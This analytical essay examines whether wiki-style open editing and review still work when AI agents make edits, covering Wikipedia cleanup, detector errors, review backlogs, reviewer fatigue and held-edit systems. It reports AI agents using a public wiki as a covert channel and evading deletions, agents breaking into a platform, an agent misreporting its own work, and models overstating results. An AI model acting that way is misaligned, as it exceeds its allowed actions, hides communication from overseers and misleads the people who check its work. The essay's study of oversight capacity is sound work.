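Wikipedia requires that readers can verify claims in the cited source. A sentence that fails this check may still be true, since the information might come from somewhere else, but a patroller has no quick way to tell. The staff probably spent far longer cleaning up the articles than the participants had spent making them.

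Wiki Education reports that most of the edits it reverted "seemed acceptable with a cursory review". This is the clearest evidence against premise 4. The staff knew which articles were suspect and had experience with Wikipedia, but they still had to open the sources to see what was wrong. They proposed deleting certain articles because the content was entirely made up, but other Wikipedians disagreed and removed several of the proposals.

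The study doesn't show how much worse AI text is than human text, because the staff didn't review a matching sample of unflagged articles in the same way, and students themselves also misread sources or attach references to the wrong sentence. Participants mostly pasted in text from the chatbots of 2022 to mid-2025, and an agent that opens each source while writing might do better. But at the panel in September 2026, Ross said that current models can produce accurate facts and suggest relevant sources, but usually fail when connecting a specific claim to a specific source. Oliver Wunsch, who teaches art history at Boston College, had found some verification failure in every flagged text from his courses. Because he checked only those texts, his finding isn't an error rate for AI writing in general.

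After the study, Wiki Education began checking participants' edits with Pangram almost immediately after they were made. This produced 1,406 alerts in the second half of 2025. Only 314 were for live articles, and most of the others were for exercises on practice pages. Staff, instructors and other Wikipedians reverted the text in the live articles, and some participants reverted their own after getting an automatic email. About 5% of the 6,357 new editors that autumn had an alert on a live article. Wiki Education had expected 25% based on the earlier trend, but without a comparison group it can't be certain that the alerts caused the lower rate.

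### False accusations

An AI detector can help patrollers find text that needs checking, but it can also flag the work of people who did nothing wrong. The detector Pangram often gave false alarms on bibliographies and outlines because they contain lists and fragments instead of plain prose. Wiki Education turned off the emails for those exercises. In other cases, Pangram correctly identified text as AI-written, but the participant hadn't generated it. They had copied a section from an existing Wikipedia article to practise on.

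People who rely on their own impression can also be wrong. *WikiProject AI Cleanup/Guide* warns editors not to trust their own judgement too much, and cites research in which heavy users of language models could tell whether an article was AI-written about 90% of the time.

The share of accusations that are false depends on how many articles are AI-written, as well as on the editor's accuracy. Suppose an editor who judges 90% of both AI-written and human-written articles correctly reads 1,000 articles, of which 50 are AI-written. She correctly identifies 45 of the 50, but she also wrongly suspects 95 of the 950 articles that people wrote. About two in three of her 140 suspicions are therefore false. The share would be one in ten only if half of the articles were AI-written.

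The same arithmetic makes it risky to revert text only because a detector flagged it. According to 林, English Wikipedia doesn't accept even a very high detector score as enough for speedy deletion. People can write in patterns that editors associate with AI, and rewording or formatting can cause detector errors. The project advises talking to whoever added the text first, and asking if it isn't clear what happened. TeBlunthuis and colleagues cite several studies in which newcomers were less likely to keep contributing after a sanction, particularly if nobody explained it clearly.

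A more basic limitation is that a detector would help only with undeclared agents. If an operator has told the wiki that an account belongs to an agent, patrollers already know that AI wrote its edits. A perfect detector would flag all of them, including the correct ones.

### Where an error is visible

Whether patrollers can notice an error depends heavily on where they have to look. Some errors are visible in the diff. Others are visible only in the source the edit relies on, or only elsewhere in the document or codebase. The table gives an example of each from the bridge article and from a program that books parcel deliveries.

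| Where the error is visible | On the wiki | In the code | What the patroller has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the diff | The new sentence ends with an offer to write more | The agent has put a password in the code | Read the changed lines |
| Only in the source | The county report gives 4,000 vehicles a week, not a day | The courier's manual asks for the weight in grams, but the code sends kilograms | Open the report or the manual |
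| Only elsewhere | A later section says the bridge was closed to vehicles for its first two years | Another file still uses the old order of the function's arguments | Read the rest of the article or search the code |

Vandalism is mostly visible in the diff, so patrollers can deal with it quickly. Premise 4 is fairly safe for vandalism, by agents as well as people. For the second kind of error, it holds only if patrollers do more than the patrol system requires. Checking the report on the bridge might take two minutes if it is online and half a day if the only copy is in an archive. Wiki Education notes that chatbots tend to cite freely available web pages rather than books and paywalled research, which at least makes their references easier to open.

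Opening the source isn't always enough either. The news outlet Next has identified some 20,000 French-language news sites as largely AI-generated. Wikipedia contained more than 30,000 references and footnotes to 2,187 of them, according to LaLIST's *Sites d’infos générés par IA* (2026). A patroller who follows such a reference may find the same claim that the edit makes, but without a reliable basis, so she also has to judge whether the site is trustworthy.

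Operators could make errors in the second group much easier to see by having the agent attach the exact source passage for each claim. A patroller would then see "4,000 vehicles a week" next to "4,000 vehicles a day". A program could check that the passage appears in the source, but the patroller would still need to watch for passages taken out of context, such as a figure for a different bridge. A Wikipedia volunteer has built a tool that checks for mismatches between claims and sources, though Lebleu says it still makes mistakes.

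Attaching the source doesn't help with errors that are visible only elsewhere, such as the outdated draft date in the grant application. A patroller has to read beyond the diff to find those.

Careful reading of a whole article doesn't catch every error. The English Wikipedia puts a different featured article on its front page each day, and editors have formally reviewed all of these. Bjork-James reports that a Wikipedian named Tilman Bayer asked GPT-5 Thinking to look for errors in them over one month. It suggested 56, and Bayer confirmed 38, about two-thirds. The reviewers and many later readers had overlooked at least those 38 errors.

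### When code passes its tests

Programmers have an advantage over wiki patrollers because automatic tests can find some errors that a reviewer wouldn't see in the diff, such as a function call that still passes its arguments in the old order.

Agents can run the tests too, and they usually fix what fails before opening the pull request. In April 2026, the maintainers of the website for OpenStreetMap, a volunteer mapping project, discussed what to do about AI pull requests that contributors had put no effort into. Paul Norman had planned to suggest stricter treatment of requests that failed the automatic checks, but the data showed him that "Most AI PRs pass CI" (the automatic checks). Norman (2026) concludes in *How should we deal with zero-effort AI PRs?* that being stricter might be part of a solution but wouldn't be enough. His comment covers one project and doesn't give the exact share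 of AI pull requests that pass.

A change can pass the tests and still be unwelcome to a maintainer. It might duplicate a function the project already has, or fix a problem in a way that makes the next change harder. Cognition, a company that makes coding agents, grades AI-written changes in *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) by whether a project's maintainer would merge them. Claude Fable 5.2 had the best score, 49.1%, in Anthropic's comparison in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026). So even the strongest models still produce many changes that a reviewer needs to reject or improve.

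Passing tests, like correct grammar in an encyclopedia article, used to give a reviewer some evidence that a stranger had taken care. They still rule out certain mistakes, but if nearly every pull request from an agent passes, they don't help much in deciding which one to read closely. Tests written by the same agent are even weaker evidence. If the agent wrongly assumes that the courier wants kilograms, it can write a test that checks for kilograms, and its code will pass.

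### The agent's own account of its work

Patrollers usually see the edit summary before they open the diff, and reviewers see the description of a pull request before the code. These texts help them decide how closely to look. An agent normally writes this text itself and may describe what it was trying to do instead of what it did, as the CooperBench agent did when it reported adding a missing check.

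The same problem occurs in longer reports. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one that they hadn't seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. The models' write-ups overstated these results. A research report leaves more room for exaggeration than a one-line summary, so the finding doesn't show how often edit summaries are wrong.

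Patrollers have a reason to read the diff before the edit summary. If an edit changes traffic figures and its summary is "fixed spelling", the diff will show that the summary is wrong. But if the summary is "checked against county report", the patroller has to open the report to find out whether it is true.

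## When edits arrive faster than people can check them

The fifth premise is that patrollers can check edits as fast as they arrive. Wikis have had some protection against falling behind because patrollers come from the same crowd as editors, so a wiki that gains editors usually gains a few patrollers too. But an operator can start a thousand AI agents in an afternoon without adding anyone to check their edits.

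### How a backlog grows

Suppose agents make 500 edits a day to a company's wiki, and its patrollers can check 300. The backlog grows by 200 edits a day and reaches 2,000 after ten days. A better diff viewer that lets the patrollers check 400 a day would halve that growth. Once the backlog is at 2,000, they would have to check 500 a day to keep it there. At 600 a day, they would clear it in 20 days.

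If the patrollers start with the oldest edits, they eventually check every edit, but one saved at the end of the tenth day waits almost a week, and the wait grows by 16 hours every day. Patrollers who work from the top of the recent-changes feed would check 300 new edits a day fairly promptly and never reach the other 200.

Being slightly faster than the average arrival rate isn't enough either. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, edits arrive at random and checks vary in length. The average number of edits in the queue, including the one being checked, is then

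ρ / (1 − ρ),

where ρ is the arrival rate divided by the checking rate. If patrollers have twice the capacity they need, ρ is 0.5 and the average is one edit. At 0.9 it is nine, and at 0.99 it is 99. Agents probably do worse than the model, because operators tend to start many at once.

Checking can also stop altogether, and the backlog then grows as fast as edits arrive. Lawfare examined an online encyclopedia where readers suggest edits and wait for approval. On its page about ChatGPT, 12 edits submitted on 24 April were approved that day, but everything submitted from May to July was still "in review". In a sample of 34,519 pages with 225,496 suggested edits, no decisions had been made in the past three months.

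### The flood on DSEWiki

DSEWiki is a 25-year-old German-language wiki for software developers. It is based in Graz, Austria, as Cornelißen points out in *Wie OpenAIs Agenten ein Grazer Wiki übernahmen* (2026), although press reports usually call it a German site. In the early summer of 2026, AI agents made about 17,000 edits to it. It had received about 20 in the previous decade, according to ICTbusiness' *OpenAI Agents Utilize Dormant German Wiki as Coordination Hub*.

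OpenAI had apparently given the agents timed tasks that involved looking things up on the web. They were only supposed to read web pages, but they began using the wiki to leave each other answers. Willison (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, gives the dates. The agents tried out edits on another wiki on 11 May and started posting to DSEWiki on 24 May. On 2 June a moderator noticed the posts and cleaned them up. On 16 June the activity increased sharply, and over the next week the agents made about 13,000 edits, an average of more than one a minute.

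Business Today (2026) reports that one moderator deleted the pages by hand, one at a time, for at least a few minutes every evening over six weeks, or tens of hours in total. From 19 June, agents were creating some 400 pages a day and the moderator was removing only about 100, so the backlog grew by about 300 pages a day. These rates are rough, because Business Today gives them for a period of five days but the agents stopped editing on 22 June. Even a moderator working twice as fast would have fallen behind by about 200 pages a day. The agents also worked around the deletions to keep their messages available.

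The clean-up took another five weeks after the edits stopped. Three days of growth at 300 pages a day would have added 900 pages to the backlog, or nine days' work at the earlier pace. Most of the backlog therefore probably built up before 19 June, unless the moderator worked more slowly after the edits stopped.

The moderator never caught up while the agents were active. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that the activity stopped abruptly after visits to the wiki from addresses tied to OpenAI. The researchers who later investigated took this as a sign that OpenAI's employees had found out and shut the agents down. One more burst of edits came on 1 and 2 July.

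Reports give different totals, partly because they count different things. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident*, quotes Thomas Larsen, one of the researchers, as saying they found about 18,000 posts by agents on the public internet. ICTbusiness gives nearly 17,000 identified agent edits on DSEWiki itself. The difference may be posts on other wikis, although ICTbusiness and Ars Technica attribute all 18,000 to DSEWiki. Reuters gives "more than 15,000" edits, which fits either total. The figure of 13,000 covers only the peak week, and Cornelißen's 13,400 posts may refer to much the same period. The figures of 100 and 400 are for pages, and a page can have many edits. The episode lasted six weeks if it ended on 22 June, or nearly two months if the July edits are included.

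### What the moderator noticed

The moderator had been deleting the edits since 2 June, so The Next Web's *OpenAI agents hijacked a German wiki for two months, researchers say* is wrong to state that nobody noticed them until late August. The claim is closer to the truth if it means that nobody recognized what the edits were until then.

The moderator took the posts for spam and treated them that way. Four independent researchers, Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen, went looking for AI agents on the open web after OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July. They worked out that the posts came from agents cooperating on a set of tasks, and published their findings on 4 September. OpenAI then confirmed the incident and called it a case of misalignment, meaning that an AI system had failed to follow human intentions.

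About half the names the agents used on the pages suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". But anyone can type a name like that, and a moderator clearing spam had little reason to believe it. The server logs later provided better evidence, because about 98.5% of the identified edits came from Microsoft's Azure data centres, which OpenAI often uses. By then the moderator had deleted much of what the agents wrote. That was the right response to spam, but it also removed evidence of what the agents had been doing.

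There was less traffic to notice on other sites. Fortune (2026) reported on 9 September that agents had reached 12 more websites. A day later, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) described volunteers still finding new ones.

### Whether a neglected wiki is a fair test

DSEWiki had almost none of the protections described in the case for the model. It had one active moderator, no crowd of people with watchlists, and software from a family whose version 1.0 dates from 2003. Wikipedia is much better defended. Greig reports in *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) that the edits to its pages that Wikimedia traced to OpenAI agents never went live.

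Better tools can make a large difference even with few people. In 2016, volunteers on the wiki of openSUSE, a version of the Linux operating system, got extensions for deleting pages in bulk and filtering new edits. About two weeks later, Boltz (2016) reported in *Wiki status update* that they had removed 6,612 spam files and more than 500 pages from the English wiki. That is about 500 items a day, more than the agents created on DSEWiki. But the volunteers had first spent a month chasing spammers and pressing server administrators before anyone installed the extensions, so a wiki that nobody maintains is unlikely to get them in time.

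Bulk deletion also depends on finding the pages that belong together. On MediaWiki, an administrator can enter a username to list every page that account created and then delete them together, as The Document Foundation explained to its own wiki's volunteers. The agents on DSEWiki used about 3,700 names, averaging fewer than five edits each, so deleting pages by username would have been hardly faster than deleting them one at a time.

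In other ways DSEWiki was an easy test. The moderator could recognise the bad pages at a glance, without checking sources, and on a site with two edits a year, almost anything new was suspect. If the agents had made 400 plausible corrections a day to a busy encyclopedia, a patroller would have needed minutes to check each one and could not have deleted them all. The case is weak evidence about well-run wikis, but it shows that premise 5 can fail when premise 4 holds.

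### Review load in ordinary work

The same imbalance appears when everyone means well. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose technology chief asked staff in June 2025 to use AI to double merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2.

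The company's total number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold, partly because more developers were active. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold, so each had about twice as many pull requests to review. The typical request also grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so by a rough estimate each reviewer had more than three times as much code to check.

People reviewed more than before, but not enough to keep up with the growth in volume. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The table applies these percentages to the growth in volume, starting from 100 pull requests.

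| What human reviewers did | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed with a written comment | 39 | 65 |
| Reviewed without a comment | 50 | 146 |
| Did not review | 11 | 99 |
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |

The number of pull requests that no person reviewed rose ninefold. Automated AI reviews covered many of these, and the share of all pull requests with such a review rose from about 19% to 84%.

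Yet the share of pull requests that reverted earlier work did not rise. After an AI-written change, its author was also no more likely to follow up within two weeks with a bug fix than with a new feature. This seems to be evidence against a sudden drop in quality, as He and colleagues argue. People often discover faulty code without a reviewer, because a program crashes or a customer complains.

But people only revert a bad change if they notice the fault. If 2% of changes are bad and people notice half of them, the revert rate is 1%. If 4% are bad and people notice a quarter, it is still 1%. With fewer people reading the code, the revert rate could stay steady while more faults go unnoticed, such as a rounding error in an invoice or a function that will be hard to change next year. He and colleagues say they can't rule out such problems.

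There were also signs of a queue. When they compared changes of similar size by the same author in the same month, AI-written ones took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to merging. The AI-written changes went through no more rounds of revision, so the extra time was probably not spent on rework. Other projects may differ. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people needed 11.8% more rounds for AI-written code.

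The company was close to an ideal customer for AI tools, with no limit on spending. In a study that MIT Sloan described in September 2026, Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. The gap alone doesn't show whether the bottleneck was review, testing or deciding what to build.

In open-source projects, much AI-written code gets no human review. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, compared agents' pull requests with people's in the same repositories. Most of the agents' requests got no review, and AI agents dominated the reviews that took place. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that people working with AI also usually had their requests closed without an explicit review. Contributors who owned little of the code got their requests through faster and with less scrutiny than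 core members did. Wiki patrollers would instead check a newcomer's edits more closely than an established editor's.

A few heavy users may account for much of the gap in human review of AI-assisted code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public repositories of 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests with no trace of AI, the same rate as in early 2024, before coding agents were in use. The rate for AI-assisted requests was typically about eight percentage points lower, but the gap vanished when results were weighted by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the rate fell from only about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%, so agents seem to have widened a gap that already existed.

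### Tired reviewers

Sending people more edits can do harm if they check less well as the load grows. The backlog arithmetic leaves this out because it counts every check as equally good. Turan (2026) analyzes this effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity* for agents that ask permission before acting.

Turan collected 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, such as installing a package or deploying a program, and deliberately included many hard cases. A language model scored each action's risk. Actions above a cut-off went to a simulated human reviewer, and the rest went ahead. The reviewer's reliability after ℓ reviews was

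r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C)),

where C is the reviewer's capacity. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. Each further review lowers the chance of a catch by two percentage points, until it levels off at 20% on the 65th.

In this simulation, asking the reviewer about every action let 57% of the dangerous ones through. Asking about 64% of actions let 42% through, because the reviewer was less tired when checking the ones that mattered. With a capacity of 50, the best setting was to ask about 72% of actions, which let 22% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 39% when asking about every action.

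The same formula shows how harmless requests can make a reviewer more likely to approve a harmful one. Suppose a system takes 50 routine actions before a dangerous one and requests approval for about 88% of them. The reviewer has then handled 44 requests, 19 over capacity, and has roughly a 40% chance of approving the dangerous action. If the system requests approval for only 26% of the routine actions, the reviewer has handled 13 requests and is still fully alert.

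No people took part in the simulation. The result follows from the assumed formula, as Turan says, and a different formula would give a different best setting. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break. The simulation does provide a way to calculate the trade-off once somebody has measured how real reviewers tire.

Real reviewers showed a similar pattern at the company that He and colleagues studied. The median reviewer kept writing about three commented reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. Either fatigue or a sensible decision to leave routine remarks to the AI reviewer could explain this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that repeated approval requests can make review reflexive long before any failure reveals it, so the two explanations are hard to tell apart from the outside.

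People who approve more without reading can also be supervising in a different way. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites data from Anthropic suggesting that experienced users let agents act without asking more often than beginners do, but also interrupt them more often. They appear to watch for trouble instead of judging every step. A patroller can't interrupt an agent that has finished before they read the feed.

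### Slowing the edits down

The most direct remedy is to limit how fast edits arrive. A limit on each account works for an enthusiastic newcomer, but probably wouldn't have helped DSEWiki. Even a strict limit of five edits a day would have allowed 3,700 names to make 18,500 edits a day.

Agents can't get around a site-wide limit by changing names. If DSEWiki had accepted only 100 new pages a day, the moderator could have kept up. But the agents would have used the whole allowance within hours, and on a busy wiki that would shut out people who wanted to contribute.

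Operators who cooperate could do better by limiting the number of unchecked edits instead of the editing speed. For example, a company could have its agents pause whenever 50 of their edits are waiting for a check. The backlog can't exceed 50, and the agents stop automatically if the patroller goes on holiday. However, the agents can't work faster than people can check their edits, which removes much of the reason for using them. The limit also encourages patrollers to approve edits without checking them properly when a colleague is waiting for results.

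### Checking larger units

Patrollers can also handle many edits at once, as the DSEWiki moderator did by deleting pages instead of individual edits. When an agent renames a product across forty pages, a patroller can check the instruction and a few of the resulting edits instead of reading forty diffs.

Grouping edits saves work only if they have a common cause. One decision can cover forty replacements of the same name, but forty unrelated corrections need forty decisions, even if the agent submits them together. Combining ten 60-line pull requests into one of 600 lines doesn't make them easier to review.

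When a patroller checks a bulk replacement by sampling pages, the errors most likely to be missed are in passages that should have been left unchanged. For example, a quotation from a 2019 press release should keep the product's old name, but the sample may not include that quotation. A program could list the replacements inside quotation marks or links so that the patroller can read each one, but someone has to anticipate these exceptions first.

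### Sending only risky edits to people

According to the Singapore Consensus, Microsoft has argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Wikipedia's scoring models already sort the feed of edits this way for vandalism.

How much it helps to check the riskiest edits first depends on how well the risk score identifies bad ones. Suppose agents make 1,000 edits a day, 50 of them bad, and patrollers can read 250 carefully. If they choose at random, they will find 12 or 13 of the bad ones on average. If a score puts 45 of the 50 among the 250 riskiest, they will find 45. But if the bad edits are fluent sentences with wrong figures, the score may be no better than choosing at random.

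On the 125 actions, Turan's scoring model could catch every dangerous one only by also flagging nearly all the safe ones. A stronger model from the same company did slightly better. Turan chose the cases to be hard, so ordinary work should be easier to sort. Three language-model reviewers, one told to be cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about rules, agreed only moderately about which actions were risky, so there was no perfect standard to sort by.

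Sorting edits by how much a mistake would matter avoids part of the difficulty. People can tell that an error in a medicine dose would be serious without knowing whether the new dose is wrong. A company could have people check every change to a price or a safety instruction, but only a sample of spelling corrections. An agent that is confidently wrong then can't avoid the check by writing a reassuring summary. This still fails if the important pages alone receive more edits than people can read.

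### AI reviewers

Of these remedies, only AI reviewers can increase as fast as the agents, because an operator who doubles the number of agents can double the number of reviewers the same day. In their study, He and colleagues show how quickly a company can come to depend on AI reviewers, but they don't measure how many faults the reviewers found. They note that researchers are only beginning to evaluate such tools.

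AI can find errors people miss, as Tilman Bayer showed by using GPT-5 Thinking to check Wikipedia's featured articles. But nobody knows how many errors the model overlooked, which is what matters if an AI reviewer replaces a person.

An AI reviewer may also miss the same things as the agent that wrote the edit. Suppose an agent makes 250 errors in a month's work, finds 200 when it checks its own drafts, and submits the other 50. A reviewer that catches 80% of errors, and whose mistakes are unrelated to the agent's, would find 40 of them and miss ten. A reviewer running the same model with the same instructions would have found most of the first 200 too, but it may well overlook most of the 50 it receives, because the model has already missed them once. A reviewer's score on ordinary errors can therefore overstate what it will catch in work that the same model has already checked. How large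 this effect is with current models is an open question.

Using a different model as the reviewer should help, but the two models may share a weakness, such as misreading a date format. Giving the reviewer evidence that the author didn't use may help more. If an agent's code sends a courier weights in kilograms when the courier's manual specifies grams, a reviewer who sees only the code and its tests will probably miss the mistake, but one who also has the manual has a good chance of finding it.

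A company could test its own review arrangement by adding known faults to the queue and counting how many the review catches. The faults should include errors that the company's agents have made and missed, because a planted spelling mistake would be too easy to catch. The same test would show how alert the human reviewers are late in the day. It would be harder to justify on a public wiki, because it would put false statements in front of readers.

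AI reviewers also produce text that someone has to deal with. At the company He and colleagues studied, review bots wrote about half of the comments on pull requests. Agents can answer many of these, but if a person has to decide which objections are sound, part of the backlog has only moved from the edits to the comments.

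## Checking before or after a change takes effect

Even if patrollers find every bad edit and undo it, some readers will have seen it first. The wiki model therefore depends on premise 6, that the harm a bad edit does before someone corrects it is tolerable. The harm from a wrong opening year in the bridge article is probably tolerable. The harm from the wrong pump price wasn't, because a customer had signed a contract before anyone undid the edit.

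The alternative is review before publication, in which readers or users don't get a change until someone approves it. Some Wikipedias have tried both this and the usual review after publication, so there is evidence about the benefits and drawbacks of holding edits back.

### How Wikipedias hold edits back

The German Wikipedia uses FlaggedRevs, a MediaWiki extension that normally shows readers the last version of a page that a reviewer approved. Editors work on the latest text.

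*The Risks, Benefits, and Consequences of Prepublication Moderation* (Tran, Champion and colleagues, 2022) describes the usual setup, in which edits by trusted contributors go live immediately. Everyone else's wait in a queue until a volunteer with reviewing rights approves, corrects or reverts them. The German Wikipedia automatically trusts an account after 300 edits, at least 30 of them with an edit summary. People without an account never qualify. An AI agent could make 300 edits in an afternoon, but the FlaggedRevs software also lets a wiki require a minimum number of days before it trusts an account.

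Edits made after an unapproved one also have to wait. Suppose a visitor without an account changes the bridge's opening year, and a trusted editor then adds a paragraph about traffic. FlaggedRevs automatically approves a trusted editor's version only if the previous version was approved. The new version also contains the unapproved year, so readers see neither change until a reviewer has dealt with the year. If an agent makes one doubtful edit to a busy page, it can delay every later edit until it is reviewed.

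The English Wikipedia has a narrower system called pending changes, which administrators turn on for individual pages to hold edits by new users and people without an account. Wikipedia's essay on pending changes caveats advises against using it on frequently edited pages, because a long backlog can build up. It adds that reviewers are often not experts on the subject and would end up in disputes on every article if they tried to judge accuracy. They look for clear problems such as vandalism and copyright violations, so a fluent sentence with the wrong traffic figure would probably pass.

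Reviewers can also lose good edits. If one person corrects the bridge's length and a vandal then deletes the whole section, a diff of all pending edits shows only the deletion. A reviewer who rejects them all loses the correction too. Wikipedia's page on reviewing pending changes therefore tells reviewers to open the page history and check each contributor's edits separately.

Holding an edit protects only readers of the approved version. According to the essay, search engines fetch the newest text through an API, approved or not. An AI agent that fetched the bridge article the same way would pick up the unapproved year.

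### Seventeen Wikipedias before and after

Critics of holding edits for review argue that newcomers will lose interest if their work doesn't appear at once, and that reviewing will take up experienced editors' time. Tran and colleagues looked for these effects in 17 of the 24 Wikipedias that had turned on FlaggedRevs. They left out the other seven, which had too few edits or lacked the necessary data.

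The study used an interrupted time series analysis. For each wiki, it took monthly figures from the 12 months before and after FlaggedRevs began, estimated the existing trend, and tested whether the figures jumped or changed direction at that point. To keep large wikis from dominating the result, it expressed each change as a number of standard deviations, a measure of how much a wiki's monthly figures usually vary.

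The study counted an edit as low-quality if someone reverted it, and as visible if readers could see it before the revert. The table gives the estimated jump when FlaggedRevs began.

| Monthly figure | People without an account | First-time editors with an account | All editors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visible reverted edits | −1.78 | −1.76 | −1.27 |
| All reverted edits | −0.54 | +0.02 | −0.40 |
| Share of edits reverted | −0.08 | +0.10 | −0.33 |
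| Number of edits | −0.63 | 0.00 | −0.32 |

The large drops in the first row show that FlaggedRevs served its main purpose. They result partly from how the measure is defined, because an edit that a reviewer reverts while it is waiting no longer counts as visible. Reviewers could still have made the drops smaller by approving bad edits without reading them, but evidently they didn't do so on a large scale.

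The system doesn't seem to have made contributors more careful. The share of edits that others reverted showed no clear change in any group.

People without an account did make fewer edits. Tran and colleagues write that this drop isn't statistically significant after they correct for running several tests. But the p-value they report, 0.003, is below their corrected threshold of 0.00625, so by their own figures the drop is significant.

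The researchers also followed nearly two million newcomers who first edited within 90 days of the change, and counted how many started another editing session within 60 days. Before FlaggedRevs, about 67% of newcomers with an account came back even if others had rejected their first edits. Afterwards the rate was about 2% lower, a small drop given that many people had expected the system to drive newcomers away.

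The averages combine wikis that differ widely. The German Wikipedia has almost 20,000 people with reviewing rights, and an edit by someone without an account typically waits two hours for review. The Russian Wikipedia has 2,422, and the typical wait is more than 13 days. The study could also have missed moderate effects, because it had an 80% chance of detecting a jump of 0.4 standard deviations and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

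In April 2018, the Hungarian Wikipedia began showing readers the latest version of each article instead of the last approved one. In Wikimedia Phabricator's *Analyze effect of huwiki FlaggedRevs configuration change on problematic edits*, volunteers report about 33% more edits by people without an account. The share of these edits that looked damaging rose from about 32% to 35%. Each month, the wiki gained roughly 2,000 useful edits, along with 500 acts of vandalism and 800 well-meant edits that needed fixing. The volunteers found no effect on whether new editors stayed.

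These results come from one wiki, the volunteers used ORES scores to estimate which edits were bad, and the number of anonymous editors had apparently started to grow before the switch. Still, they fit the drop that Tran and colleagues found. A wiki that holds edits back seems to lose some casual contributions, many of them good, but not many people who would have become regular editors.

### What changes when an agent makes the edit

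The worry about discouraging newcomers mostly doesn't apply to AI agents, because an agent doesn't lose interest when its edits fail to appear. Its operator might give up for business reasons if useful work sat in a queue for 13 days.

The delay itself still causes problems. When an agent corrects a faulty step in an installation guide, people keep following the old instructions until someone approves the change. If the agent needs the new text for its next task, it has to wait or build on a change that a reviewer may reject.

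Reviewers' time is as scarce as before, and held edits can pile up. *Understanding Suggested Edits in Stack Overflow* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and colleagues, 2026) gives an idea of how much reading it takes to stop one harmful edit. Stack Overflow is a site where programmers answer each other's questions. Users with fewer than 2,000 reputation points can only suggest changes to other people's posts, and each suggestion normally needs two approvals.

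Reviewers rejected 15.67% of the 3.9 million suggested edits in the study. The researchers read 690 of the rejected edits and found that more than half made trivial changes, such as adjusting the formatting. About a quarter were harmful, for example because they broke working code or inserted advertising. Rejected harmful edits therefore made up about 4% of all suggested edits, so reviewers had to read about 25 edits, most of them at least twice, for each harmful one they stopped.

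Another 147,453 suggestions failed only because they clashed with someone else's edit while waiting. Shanto and colleagues left these out of their main analysis, but the number is close to the roughly 155,000 harmful edits that their sample implies. An agent could redo a clashing edit more easily than a person, though someone would have to review the new version.

Shanto and colleagues also tested whether reviewers could read fewer edits. Their best model ranked edits by how likely reviewers were to reject them. Reading the top 52.3% would have caught 80.8% of the rejected edits, and reading the top 14.6% would have caught 41.7%. But most rejected edits were harmless, so the study doesn't show how many harmful ones would get through. Accepted and rejected edits differed most in the contributor's past acceptance rate, which is a much weaker guide to the next edit when several agents share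 an account.

### Suggestions, branches and permission prompts

People who work with agents have several ways to check a change before it takes effect. Word processors such as Google Docs have a suggestion mode, which keeps the old wording in place and shows the proposed wording next to it until someone accepts or rejects the change. This works well for five changes to a contract, but with 200, the document becomes hard to read and reviewers are tempted to accept them all at once.

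A coding agent can work on a branch, which is a separate copy of the code. There it can build on its own unapproved work without holding up anyone else, whereas an unapproved wiki edit would hold up other editors. Reviewers then get one finished pull request. Adobe uses this arrangement for pages with prices and promotions in more than 90 countries, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). However, the longer a branch waits, the more likely it is to conflict with other changes.

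A permission prompt pauses the agent before a single action, such as deleting a folder, so that the user can approve or reject it. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of these prompts. By August the figure was 97%, according to Anthropic. Most of the actions were probably safe, so a high rate doesn't prove that people had stopped reading. But the same users rejected 39% of the plans that the agent showed them before starting work. A plan may be easier to judge than an isolated command, and people may also reject a plan because they have thought of a better one.

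Anthropic tested how well people read the prompts by hiring 1,053 testers, who knew they were in a coding study but not what it measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while an automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers blocked about 17% of them early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

In Turan's simulation of tired reviewers, a fresh reviewer caught every dangerous action. Like the simulated reviewers, the testers got worse as they saw more prompts, but they missed most dangerous commands from the start. They might have been more careful with their own projects, where a mistake would have had consequences for them. Anthropic also had an interest in the result because it was using the study to justify replacing prompts with its automatic check.

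Anthropic reports that 62% of users had at some point switched off the prompts or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. Even new users let the agent run without asking in about 20% of sessions, according to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*.

The automatic check combines review before and after a change takes effect. The agent can edit files inside the project without asking, because people can review those edits later through version control. That reasoning holds only if the user has committed their work. Actions that could do more damage, such as running most commands or changing files elsewhere, go through the check first.

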